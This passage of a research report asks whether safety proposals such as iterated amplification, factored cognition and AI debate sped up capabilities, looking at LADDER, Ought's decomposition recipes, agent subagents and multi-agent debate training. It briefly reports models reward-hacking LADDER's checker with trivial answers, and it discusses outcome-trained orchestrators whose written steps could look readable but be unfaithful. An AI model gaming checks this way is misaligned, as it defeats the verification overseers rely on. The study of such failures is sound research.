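*LADDER: Self-Improving LLMs Through Recursive Problem Decomposition* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), whose subtitle would also fit Ought's research, describes a way to teach language models to solve integrals. The model writes easier versions of a hard integral, then easier versions of those, up to three levels down. It then trains on the whole collection by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Here the program compares the proposed solution with a numerical calculation at five random points.

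Simonds and Yoshiyama had Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, write about 500 variants of each of ten training problems. Training on the variants raised its score on 100 test problems from 1% to 82%. Training on the ten original problems alone never got it above 3%, and the score soon fell to zero. The starting score was low partly because they chose problems that the small model could not solve and a larger one, GPT-4o, could. A model with 7 billion parameters went from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition.

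LADDER then let that model practise on variants of each exam question it had missed, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI's o1 had scored 80%, but the comparison favours LADDER because a question counted as solved if the model got it right at any point during 100 steps of practice, with a checker confirming the answer, and o1 had no checker.

Amplification answers a question by combining the answers to its parts, for example by adding the sums of two halves of a list. LADDER, despite its subtitle, uses easier integrals as exercises and does not combine their solutions into a solution of the original. The exercises give the model practice at the right level of difficulty. The 2018 experiments also needed such practice, so Christiano and colleagues started every puzzle at a small size and made it larger as the model improved.

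The bigger difference is that LADDER uses a checker, as expert iteration does. The checker keeps the model from learning its own mistakes, but only to the extent that the check is sound. Early in the project, models hacked the reward by returning trivial answers, such as the integral sign itself, so Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters against this. A flawed checker would train the model to exploit it as reliably as unchecked training would teach it to drop a carry.

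Simonds and Yoshiyama present LADDER as an extension of STaR and of earlier research in which a model invented and solved its own programming puzzles. They cite neither expert iteration nor iterated amplification. Christiano appears in their reference list as one of many co-authors of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Alignment researchers did shape the methods that Simonds and Yoshiyama knew, but through human feedback training rather than iterated amplification.

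*Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025), which turns slow reasoning into fast answers for writing code, groups its approach with methods such as step-by-step prompting, tree search and self-play. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which trains models on progressively simplified reasoning, cites LADDER. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, but the acknowledged links lead back to STaR, and through it to expert iteration. This line of work would very probably look the same without the safety proposals.

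The case for a capability externality is stronger on tasks without a checker, which amplification was designed for. Even there, Yu and colleagues completed a round of amplification using a consistency filter, and they explained the idea by comparing it to driving. Alignment researchers could claim credit only for capability gains that came from making many rounds work on such tasks. None of these experiments attempted that on real tasks.

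### Keeping the aims intact

Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) argues that even in Go, where people usually judge a program only by whether it wins, one can separate what a program is trying to do from how good it is at doing it. A weak program may be trying to win and failing. A strong search using arbitrary ratings of positions would be very good at reaching highly rated positions, but it might lose every game.

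On Mennen's account, AlphaGo Zero's search finds better moves and exposes positions that the network has rated wrongly. Retraining the network then loses a little of both gains, because the network only approximates the search. The program improves because the search gains more than the retraining loses. Mennen thought iterated amplification should work the same way, with added computing power raising ability and the human overseer restoring the right aims. Distillation can be imperfect as long as the next round of amplification can correct any problems it introduces.

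That is a harder condition to meet than in Go. A program that misjudges Go positions eventually loses games, whether or not a person notices the mistake. If a model that plans holidays has learned to favour hotels that look good in photographs, no such result reveals it, and the person has to notice it in the answers to the subquestions. Comments under Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero similarly argue that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, which gives the program a signal that amplification lacks. One reply accepts that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and adds that this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

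A developer who cares only about capability can skip most of the safety work, which is making sure that distillation does not change what the model is trying to do. For integrals or code, the checker measures everything such a developer wants, so the loop of amplification and distillation runs without an overseer.

One commenter under the same post argued that if distillation may use only kinds of training that people can trust, the result will probably fall well short of what unrestricted training would produce. The commenter gave a 5% chance that building an aligned agent by iterated amplification would take OpenAI at most twice as long as building a generally intelligent agent while ignoring safety, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art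 agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

Both are guesses, and the commenter admitted to having no strong evidence either way. The commenter also expects that replacing the safe distillation step in a working amplification scheme with the most powerful training available would produce a more capable system. If that is right, better ways of amplifying a model would help careless developers at least as much as careful ones, while better ways of checking a distilled model would mainly help developers who want to check.

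## Task decomposition and agent scaffolds

The amplification step of iterated amplification can run without additional training, as a scaffold around an existing model. A scaffold takes a few model calls to try and almost no effort to copy, so a good one can spread much faster than a new training method. If factored cognition has made AI systems more capable, the effect is likely to show up in scaffolds.

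### From people to programs

Ought began by having people decompose tasks. Patchwork, one of its early tools, was a command-line program in which a user worked on a question by breaking it into further questions. Mosaic let users do the same in a web browser. In an experiment called relay programming, programmers worked together on puzzles like those in Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems.

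By 2022, language models could do the work that people had done in Ought's earlier experiments. *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches readers to write "recipes", programs that describe how to break down a task. The primer's library can run the same recipe in several modes. In machine mode, a model such as GPT-3 answers every call. In human mode, the person at the keyboard answers, and in augmented mode that person starts from the model's answer.

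### One recipe, step by step

The question in Ought's *One-step amplification* is what effect creatine, a food supplement popular with athletes, has on cognition. The recipe has three steps.

1. The program asks the model for subquestions that would help. These include what creatine is, what cognition is and whether creatine has side effects on cognition.
2. It sends each subquestion to the model in a separate call, all at the same time.
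3. It pastes the subquestions and their answers above the original question, and asks the model to answer that question using the background where it helps.

GPT-3's direct answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. After the three steps, its answer was that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others no significant effect. Ought's *Recursive amplification* adds a depth setting, which lets subquestions have their own subquestions. At depth 2, the answer was that the evidence is inconclusive and more research is needed.

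The later answers sound more careful and are probably better, but GPT-3 looked nothing up at any depth. Its statements about "some studies" came from its training, and nobody scored the answers against the literature. One subanswer also repeated a vaguer form of the original claim, that creatine helps people with certain medical conditions, and the program passed it along as background without marking it as doubtful.

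The number of model calls grows quickly with depth. Suppose the model proposes five subquestions each time. A direct answer takes one call. At depth 1 the recipe takes seven: one to propose subquestions, five to answer them and one to combine the answers. At depth 2 each of the five answers takes seven calls, so the total is 2 + 5 × 7 = 37, and at depth 3 it is 187.

The recipe also answers each subquestion without its context. For example, it answers "What is cognition?" with no indication that the parent question is about creatine. Ought leaves passing the parent question down as an exercise for the reader. Hiding context keeps the parts independent, but a subquestion can then get a correct answer that doesn't help answer the parent question.

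### Checking, tools and the step to agents

Other recipes in the primer check answers. One example is a word problem about how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes two dozen cookies four times. GPT-3 gave the right answer, 6, a 7% chance of being correct. When the prompt also included the full working, that rose to 32%. When the recipe instead checked each of the four steps separately, assuming the earlier ones were right, the model gave them 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%.

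Each of the four steps has a probability above half, but multiplying them gives only about an 18% chance that all four are right, less than the 32% the model gave the whole solution at once. Stuhlmüller and colleagues point this out and ask how anyone could then become confident in a long argument. The question is a fair one for factored cognition in general, since a longer breakdown has more steps that could be wrong. The estimates also come from a weak checker, GPT-3, which did not assign a high probability to 12 × 8 = 96.

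Giving the model a tool is often the better remedy. When asked to multiply 578,921 by 12,312, GPT-3 gave a number of roughly the right size but with most of its digits wrong. A recipe that has the model write the expression for a Python interpreter, then returns the result, gets the correct answer of 7,127,675,352. For the value of $500 after 16 years at 3.7% interest, the model gave a little over a million dollars on its own and $894.19 with the interpreter.

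The primer's chapter on choosing actions combines these pieces by having the model choose among seven things a program could do with a question, including answering directly, running a debate, splitting the question, searching the web and running a computation. The model chooses once in the one-shot version, while in the iterative version it sees the result of each action before choosing the next, which is the basic loop of what people now call an AI agent. The model then breaks down the task as it goes, instead of following a breakdown written by the programmer.

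### Process and outcomes

Ought wanted the steps laid out partly to get better answers and partly so that developers could supervise them. Ought (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes, where developers adjust a machine learning system according to its final results, from supervising process, where they judge whether each step is the right thing to do at that point. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of relying on process. Engineers had no long record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it.

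Ought's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. They first specify which supplement and what benefit they hope for, then search for studies. For each study, they ask whether its participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail, summarise the rest, and broaden the question if none are left. A person can demonstrate or correct any of these steps in a few minutes, without waiting to see whether the iron helped.

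Ought argues that working this way is safer because a system that nobody trains on final results has no outcome measure to game. It also openly argues that the approach improves capabilities. AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, as in keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research give slow feedback or none, but AI can get better at them too if developers can reduce the work to short steps. Ought calls this "better differential capabilities". Researchers intend this gain, so it is hardly a side effect, but it also reaches careless developers.

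Ought also recognised that its approach might lose to training all the parts of a system together. Developers who start from a sensible breakdown of a task can nearly always raise a given score this way, but the parts then drift away from their original meanings. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game, predicting the next state from the current state and a move. Because training tunes all the components jointly to predict rewards, those states need not represent anything a person would recognise as a game position.

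Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to networks trained end to end. Ought thought that process-based systems might resist a similar shift, for instance if one component reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that blurred the roles of the others. It considered this tendency much weaker than the one towards outcome-based systems, but still hoped that most systems would be largely process-based, with a little outcome training mixed in, by the time AI transformed the economy.

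### What decomposition bought

EleutherAI, a research collective that works on open language models, tested factored cognition on GPT-3 with arithmetic. In one experiment, the model evaluated nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either directly or by writing down each intermediate step. In another, it evaluated functions that each call the previous one twice, using one query to list the values it needed and further queries to find and combine them.

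| Depth of nesting | Expressions, answered at once | Expressions, step by step | Branching functions, answered at once | Branching functions, split into queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting the work multiplied accuracy at every depth where the direct method got any answers right, but accuracy still fell sharply as the problems grew. With branching functions, errors compound as they did in the earlier addition example. If h calls g twice and each g calls f twice, one value of h depends on seven evaluations that all have to be right.

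EleutherAI also ruled out the possibility that writing out steps helps only because the model does more computation than when it answers at once. The experimenters padded the direct questions with blank spaces to make the amount of computation similar. Padding made the results slightly worse, so the improvement came from the written intermediate values.

Only the branching experiment is factored cognition in Ought's sense. In the nested experiment, the model wrote all its steps in a single reply with everything in context, which researchers now call chain of thought. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five options each, nothing helped. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without worked examples, and guessing gives 20%. EleutherAI's explanation is that the hard part of those problems is a single step, such as seeing that distance equals speed times time, which the worked solutions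 don't break down further.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, is better controlled. It used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single reply. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that leaves out the original question. For example, to decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, one call identifies Scooby-Doo as a Great Dane, others give the sizes of a Great Dane and a pouch, and a final call combines the answers.

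Radhakrishnan and colleagues mainly studied faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning is what leads the model to its answer. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it and checked whether the answer changed. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cut reasoning | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt (points) |
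|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reasoning | 79.7% | n/a | n/a | −10.5 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Chain of thought added 6.3 points to the model's accuracy, and factored decomposition added 2.1. Anyone who wanted only a more capable system in 2023 would have chosen chain of thought, which is also simpler and uses less compute. Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave people more reason to trust the model's reasoning. The two decomposition methods differ mainly in whether the subquestions share a context, and the one with a shared context did worse against misleading prompts than plain chain of thought. So protection against misleading prompts seems to come from hiding the context, and the question-and-answer format alone doesn't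 provide it.

The safety-minded method was 4.2 points less accurate than the obvious alternative, which is close to the opposite of a capability externality. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their results are of little use for predicting how much decomposition would improve a current model.

### Did the agent builders get it from Ought?

Influence inside the safety community is easy to document. The primer's chapters on amplification cite the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and EleutherAI presented its experiments as a test of factored cognition. The same chapters also cite a 2020 paper on splitting questions by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which came out of ordinary research on question answering. Perez later became one of the senior researchers on the Anthropic study. That study cites question-answering research from 2021 and 2022 for the general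 method of answering through subquestions. Researchers who wanted computers to answer questions with several parts had good reason to try splitting them.

Three prompting methods from 2022 made decomposition popular among people with no particular interest in alignment: least-to-most prompting, decomposed prompting and self-ask. In least-to-most prompting, the model solves a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one. Decomposed prompting sends each part of a problem to a prompt written for that kind of part. In self-ask, the model asks itself follow-up questions. There is no established link between factored cognition and any of these methods, and least-to-most prompting takes its name from educational psychology.

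The same goes for Auto-GPT, which became famous in spring 2023 for giving GPT-4 a goal and letting it plan and act in a loop. LangChain, a widely used library for chaining model calls, is a slightly different case. It appeared in October 2022, a month after Ought's library, and a glossary in its early documentation listed the primer as reading on the subject. Its developers evidently knew of Ought's work by then, but that doesn't show that they took the design from it.

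Paul Christiano did not think step-by-step prompting or language model agents depended on particular inventors, though he perhaps had the best claim to have thought of agents first. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he recalls describing something very like them in blog posts in 2015 and 2016. He also writes that people independently discovered step-by-step prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release, that OpenAI staff had discussed it before the model was trained, and that developers came up with tools like LangChain and Auto-GPT more than once. Christiano was arguing that publishing information about agents does little harm, so independent discovery suited his case. But his account also reduces his own credit and is consistent with the dates.

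The scaffolds that spread meet the resemblance criterion of the three-way test from the start of the report, but there is little evidence that the research influenced them. A counterfactual effect of more than a few months also seems unlikely, because by 2022 anyone with access to GPT-3 could try splitting a task among several calls in an afternoon.

### The 2023 argument about agents

Christiano's post mainly defended publishing what AI systems can and can't do, but he began by arguing that building capable systems out of language model agents is unusually safe. Such an agent pursues a goal through individual steps that a person would approve of, and its parts pass readable text to each other. It doesn't need a measurable target of the kind that invites reward hacking. If scaffolds contribute more of a system's ability, developers can also reach any given level of ability with weaker models,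 which he considered less likely to be deceptive.

Christiano also argued that if companies spend billions on bigger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents will be left undone until someone makes them all at once. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he was open to anything from no slowdown to 0.9 of a day. He also thought a day of preparation later was worth at least two days now. He was still ambivalent about improving agents, leaning slightly towards it being good. He advised against speeding up agent progress as a way to improve safety, because capability researchers were already speeding it up.

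Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that might never matter. He said that Auto-GPT didn't really work, and that chatbots trained on human feedback were learning to plan internally and give short answers. He expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to audit or align. He ranked this among the worst ways AI could develop.

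Habryka also distinguished factored cognition, which starts a separate process on a subproblem and passes its result back up, from prompting tricks such as telling a model to think step by step. People often confuse the two. He had been looking for a fair task where factored cognition beat good prompting and hadn't found one. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose developers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that they mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further by training the model and keeping the scaffold simple.

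Christiano answered with predictions that people could check later:

- The gap between a model's snap answers and its answers with reasoning, tools or decomposition would keep growing.
- There was a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would clearly improve performance by about as much as chain of thought.
- Models trained end to end would go on using reasoning steps that at least look comprehensible to people, and would break tasks into comprehensible pieces.
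- End-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably less than training on human feedback had.

Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less honest guide to what a model was doing as models improved.

### Subagents in 2025 and 2026

Christiano's first prediction was right. Since late 2024 the strongest models have written long reasoning before they answer, and most serious agents rely on tools. His last prediction was wrong, because developers got those reasoning abilities largely by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and the gains were far from marginal. Habryka was right about which method would drive progress.

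The 50% prediction is harder to settle because the answer depends on the task. Anthropic's engineers reported in June 2025 that a lead model with several subagents, each working in its own context, beat a single model by 90.2% on their internal test of research questions. They attributed much of the advantage to using more computation. Systems of this kind used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The gain came on broad searches that could be split into independent parts, and the engineers thought most coding tasks were harder to divide that way.

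The same month, Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued against the whole design. In its example, one subagent builds the background for a Flappy Bird clone and another builds the bird. Neither sees what the other has decided, and the pieces don't match. Hidden context caused the same problem on a small scale in the creatine recipe. A subagent can find the dates of a company's mergers alone, but two subagents designing one screen need to know about each other's decisions as they work.

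Decomposition has a clearer advantage on very long inputs. In 2023 Christiano said he had no strong view on elaborate decomposition unless context length turned out to be a serious limit. In late 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab described recursive language models, which store a long document outside the model's context as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search and split the document and calls copies of itself on the pieces. They reported that this method handles inputs about a hundred times longer than the model's context window. Ought had been using pointers to long texts for the same purpose since 2018, with people in place of models.

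Hiding context helps about as much as chain of thought on some kinds of work, mainly wide searches and texts too long to read at once. It can hurt on work whose parts depend closely on each other. Christiano gave even odds to a clear general improvement. The improvement has been large, but only in some places, so I would not call it a win for either him or Habryka. But Habryka was looking for one fair task where a separate process beats good prompting, and that has been found.

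Developers also began training models to delegate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in January 2026 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its model Kimi K2.5 to split a job among as many as 100 subagents. This combines two approaches that the two men had contrasted in 2023. The model breaks tasks into parts, as Ought wanted, but no person designs the breakdown. Instead, training rewards whichever breakdown gets the job done, which is the kind of learning from results that Ought feared.

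### Can people still read the parts?

Christiano's third prediction, that the pieces would go on looking comprehensible, has mostly come true, even for models trained on results. A lead model must instruct its subagents in ordinary language because they are language models that learned from human writing. The subagents also use search engines, files and programming languages that people made for themselves.

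He claimed only that it would look comprehensible, which is less than Ought wanted. MuZero's component still counted as a model of the game even though training no longer required it to be one. Similarly, an orchestrator trained only on results could give a subagent an instruction that reads like a request to check the figures, even though the subagent's report has no effect on what happens next. The tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran in 2023 would catch this, because they involve changing or cutting a subagent's report and seeing whether the final answer changes. In their study, separate contexts made the reported steps matter more, but their model had not learned to delegate by reinforcement learning, and one that had might behave differently.

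The other difficulty is the amount of text. If 100 subagents each write 5,000 words while working on a task, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 33 hours to read it all. People could read a sample or have another model read everything, but the second option requires trusting that model.

Developers can combine process and outcome supervision when agents write software. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described porting it with about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One engineer can read 50 workflows and judge whether each is sensible, which is a kind of process supervision. The resulting code is much longer, but outcome supervision works unusually well for a port because engineers can run the old version's tests on the new one. An engineer who trusts the tests has little reason to read what the agents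 wrote to each other.

In software, a failing test exposes a bad breakdown of a task within minutes. No such test exists for a person with a question about iron supplements, or for a government weighing a policy whose effects will take decades to appear. Ought developed recipes for these cases, where it matters most that somebody reads the intermediate steps and where a trained orchestrator has the least feedback to learn from. Systems built for software are weak evidence about whether decomposition works in these cases.

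## Debate between models as a way to get better answers

A scaffold can split a question into parts, or it can give the whole question to several copies of a model, show each copy what the others wrote, and let them revise their answers. Researchers usually call this inference-time debate "multi-agent debate," although the copies mostly just exchange drafts. There is no winner and no judge who might be fooled. The purpose is to get more questions right, so any improvement is a gain in capability by design.

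### How the copies discuss a question

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known version. Its main experiments used three copies of a chatbot and two rounds. In the first round each copy answered alone, and in the second each copy read the other two answers and wrote a new one.

Suppose three copies of a model are asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. Two copies work out that it gets 25 miles per gallon and answer 300 miles. The third mistakes the 4 gallons for 4 miles per gallon and answers 48. In the second round, the third copy reads the others' working, corrects its mistake and answers 300.

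Du and colleagues tested the procedure on six tasks, including arithmetic, chess moves and facts about people's lives. It did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 77% for one copy to 85% after discussion.

In the car example, however, the three copies could have voted after the first round and also got 300. Discussion beats a vote only when most copies are wrong at first and then switch to the answer of the one that is right. It does worse when copies that were right switch to a wrong answer. On the maths problems, a plain vote among three copies scored 81%. Discussion scored four points higher on this test of 100 problems, but it used six answers per question instead of three.

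### Discussion against voting

Taking a majority vote over several answers removes many mistakes when those mistakes are independent. If a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right about 68% of the time. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2023) compared several kinds of debate with voting and similar methods. It found that debate did not reliably do better, although some versions outperformed the other methods after careful tuning.

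Choi, Zhu and Li offered a theoretical explanation in 2025, which *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended. For example, a copy's opinion might consist of 10 units of evidence, 6 of which favour the right answer. Reading its peers' answers adds 3 units. The peers are copies of the same model, so on average they are also right 60% of the time, and 1.8 of the 3 units favour the right answer. The copy now has 7.8 of 13 units behind the right answer, which is still 60%. On average, the copies are no more accurate than before, so any improvement has to come from the vote at the end.

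A copy gains from the discussion only if it can tell good working from bad. Suppose its own checking adds another 2 units and puts 1.8 of them on the right answer, where its existing opinion would have put 1.2. It then has 9.6 units out of 15, or 64%. In general, if a share p of the evidence favours the right answer before a round, the expected share afterwards is

p + δ / (S + C),

where S is the evidence the copy already had, C is the evidence the round adds, and δ is the extra support that checking gives to the right answer (0.6 units in this case). A second round of the same kind raises the share only to about 66.6%, because the pile is already larger.

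Discussion also weakens the final vote, since copies that have read the same drafts tend to make the same mistakes. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, N copies whose answers have correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, five copies count as about 1.7 independent voters.

Their measurements fit this account. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by ordinary RLVR, with a program checking its answers, and tested it on four sets of maths problems.

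| Procedure | Answers written per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 3 copies | 3 | 49.6% |
| Vote among 5 copies | 5 | 52.8% |
| 3 copies discuss once, then vote | 6 | 50.5% |
| Vote among 7 copies | 7 | 51.6% |
| 5 copies discuss once, then vote | 10 | 52.9% |

Three copies that discussed the question wrote six answers and did worse than a vote among five copies without discussion. Adding a round of discussion to the five copies doubled the number of answers and gained 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues shortened the answers in the seven-copy setting so that the discussion would fit into the context window. The vote among seven would probably have done better with full-length answers.

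These gaps are small, and two of the test sets contain only 30 problems each, so one problem in either set moves the average by 0.8 points. But measuring compute by the number of answers favors discussion, because it leaves out the compute each copy uses to read the others' drafts. On this evidence, voting is the better choice for someone with a fixed compute budget and an untrained group of copies.

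### Training on an answer key

The theory suggests training models to judge each other's working. In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a similar reason for training models to collaborate, which is that prompting alone may not improve their performance.

Liu and colleagues' method trains a model on disagreements among its own answers. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program checks each against the answer key. The training program then picks one answer with the most common result and one with the second most common, and shows the model both in random order so that it can't learn to favor whichever comes first. After reading the pair, the model writes up to eight new answers, the program checks those too, and training uses both sets of answers.

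The 8-billion-parameter version improved most. Five copies trained in the ordinary way scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a discussion. Five copies trained with self-debate scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after a discussion. The average score for a single answer also rose, from 52.7% to 56.3%, though some of this gain may come from extra practice, since the method has the model write twice as many answers per problem.

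At similar compute, the advantage over voting disappears. Three copies of the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% after a discussion that produced six answers, while a vote among five answers scored 54.2%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a large vote did better still, scoring 65.0% with 32 samples per problem on three of the test sets and four samples on the other. The training therefore made discussion roughly worth its compute, and it also made the model better at working alone, which is more useful to a developer.

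In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for different roles. Three generators answer a question, then three critics read those answers and write their own. The copies differ only in small sets of added weights. They are rewarded mostly for matching the answer key and partly for brevity. They averaged 41.9% accuracy on five maths tests, compared with 39.9% for six untrained copies in the same arrangement.

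The critics' reward was supposed to teach them to be right where the generators were wrong. A critic earns 2 points for a correct answer, minus twice the generators' average accuracy on that question. Ignoring any reward for brevity, if two of the three generators were right, a correct critic gets 0.67 and a wrong one gets −1.33. If none were right, a correct critic gets 2 and a wrong one gets 0. Being right is always worth 2 points more than being wrong, because the same amount is subtracted either way. The subtraction therefore cannot, on average, push critics towards the questions that generators miss. Consistent with this, replacing it with the standard calculation lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, which was within the noise.

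Two other models built on the same base scored higher in the same six-copy arrangement, at 43.1% and 44.3%, after ordinary reinforcement learning on much more data. Pulici and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare their method with voting at equal compute. That comparison is important because their score is the average accuracy of the three critics, and a critic could beat the average generator just by copying the most common of the three answers it reads.

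### Two rivals with a referee

*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports a much larger gain from a reward that does favour succeeding where the other model failed. Two models take turns as drafter and challenger. Each is again a small set of weights added to a shared base, here Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The drafter solves a problem. The challenger reads a summary of that solution without the final answer, then solves the problem itself. It earns 2 points for a correct answer, or 3 if the drafter was wrong, plus a little for correct formatting.

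This extra point changes how much a correct answer is worth, whereas subtracting the drafter's result does not. Beliaev also tried the subtraction, and explains that it has no average effect because the challenger's answer cannot change the amount subtracted. That version scored 49%, close to the 46% of a pair trained without competition.

The main test used 300 difficult maths problems that the models had not seen in training:

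| System | Passes per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1 | 30% |
| Untrained pair, each revising after reading the other's attempt | 2 | 34% |
| Ordinary RLVR, with the model revising its own answer | 2 | 35% |
| Pair trained to read drafts, no bonus | 2 | 46% |
| Pair trained with the bonus | 2 | 61% |

The trained pair also outscored an ordinarily trained model about seven times larger, which got 59%. The drafter alone reached 46%, so roughly half of the gain over ordinary training does not need a second model when the system is in use.

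Those numbers are striking for so small a change, but there are reasons to wait for a replication. Each figure comes from a single training run. The pair can work in either order, and Beliaev reports whichever order did better on the test problems. Beliaev does not compare the results with a vote. The gain over ordinary training was smaller for larger base models and on programming problems. Beliaev also admits that the bonus may have worked simply by giving more weight to hard cases, in which case rivalry has little to do with the gain.

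*Agon* resembles the 2018 debate game more than the other methods do, but it lacks the incentive to mislead that makes debate hard to get right. The drafter is rewarded only for its own solution, and the challenger gets nothing for a wrong answer. Because an answer key settles every contest, the method cannot be used as it stands on the questions that debate was invented for.

### Training on consensus

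Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta (2026) kept the discussion but removed the answer key in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. They had three copies of a small model discuss a problem for two rounds. Answers that agreed with the final majority became good examples and the rest bad ones. They then trained the model to make the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. This is a round of amplification and distillation in which a discussion replaces the person who splits up the question.

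They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained most on competition maths:

- A single answer went from 22.9% to 46.0% correct.
- A vote after discussion went from 32.8% to 59.7%.

For the same model, training on consensus worked about as well as training on the known answers. With one of the training methods, a group of copies of the model scored 44.8% on competition maths after training on consensus and 48.6% after training on the known answers. On grade-school maths, the scores were 84.2% and 83.2%, respectively.

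Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the 256 tokens that Samanta and colleagues allowed. Untrained models often reached the limit before finishing. One problem asks where two cyclists meet if they start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles an hour. The untrained model set up the wrong equation, found that they would meet after zero hours, started again and was cut off mid-sentence. After training, it gave the correct answer, 27 miles from the first city, in a few lines. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning, but a model that already has room to finish its answers would still gain less from the training.

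Debate compared better with voting as a training method than as a way of answering questions. On competition maths, training the 8-billion-parameter model on debate raised the accuracy of a single answer by 17.1 points. Training it on a vote among the first-round answers added 3.7 points with the same training method and 7.5 with another. Debate came first in six of eight such comparisons, and the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better with voting in the other two. The debate runs had the advantage of a second round of answers, but a developer needs that round only during training, because the finished model can answer alone.

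Repeating the process brought further gains, each smaller than the last. Yu and colleagues had run only one round at Meta in 2024, and these results are some evidence that amplification without a checker can run for more than one round on real maths problems. A mistake that all the copies share, such as the missing carry in the addition example, is still a danger because it survives the vote. Samanta and colleagues list the amplification of existing biases among the method's limitations.

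### What these methods owe to the safety proposal

Like AI safety via debate, all of these methods have models respond to each other's answers. The papers' citations show that they took little else from it. Du and colleagues cited Irving and colleagues as similar work in which people make the decision, and described their own approach as a "society of minds". Samanta and colleagues mention the 2018 proposal in passing as a framework that uses consensus between models. This is a misreading, because the proposal's debaters are opponents who have no reason to agree.

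Pulici and colleagues cite the proposal mainly to set it aside. They use "debate" in Du's sense of copies revising their answers, and do not claim that the copies argue with or persuade each other. Liu and colleagues do not cite it. Beliaev comes closest to acknowledging its influence, crediting Irving and colleagues with first proposing a judged contest as a way to supervise reasoning. But he lists this beside other contests between models, including the generative adversarial networks of 2014, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones.

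*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, is among the best-known experiments on debate before a judge. It found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. None of the four training papers discusses it, though it would be an obvious study to cite for anyone who had taken the method from the safety literature.

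The safety proposal may have supplied the name and helped make the idea familiar, but it probably didn't make the methods arrive much sooner. Voting among samples came from ordinary research on reasoning, and putting one copy's answer into another copy's prompt takes a few lines of code. Liang and colleagues released another version of multi-agent debate, with opposing sides and a judge, in the same month that Du and colleagues released theirs.

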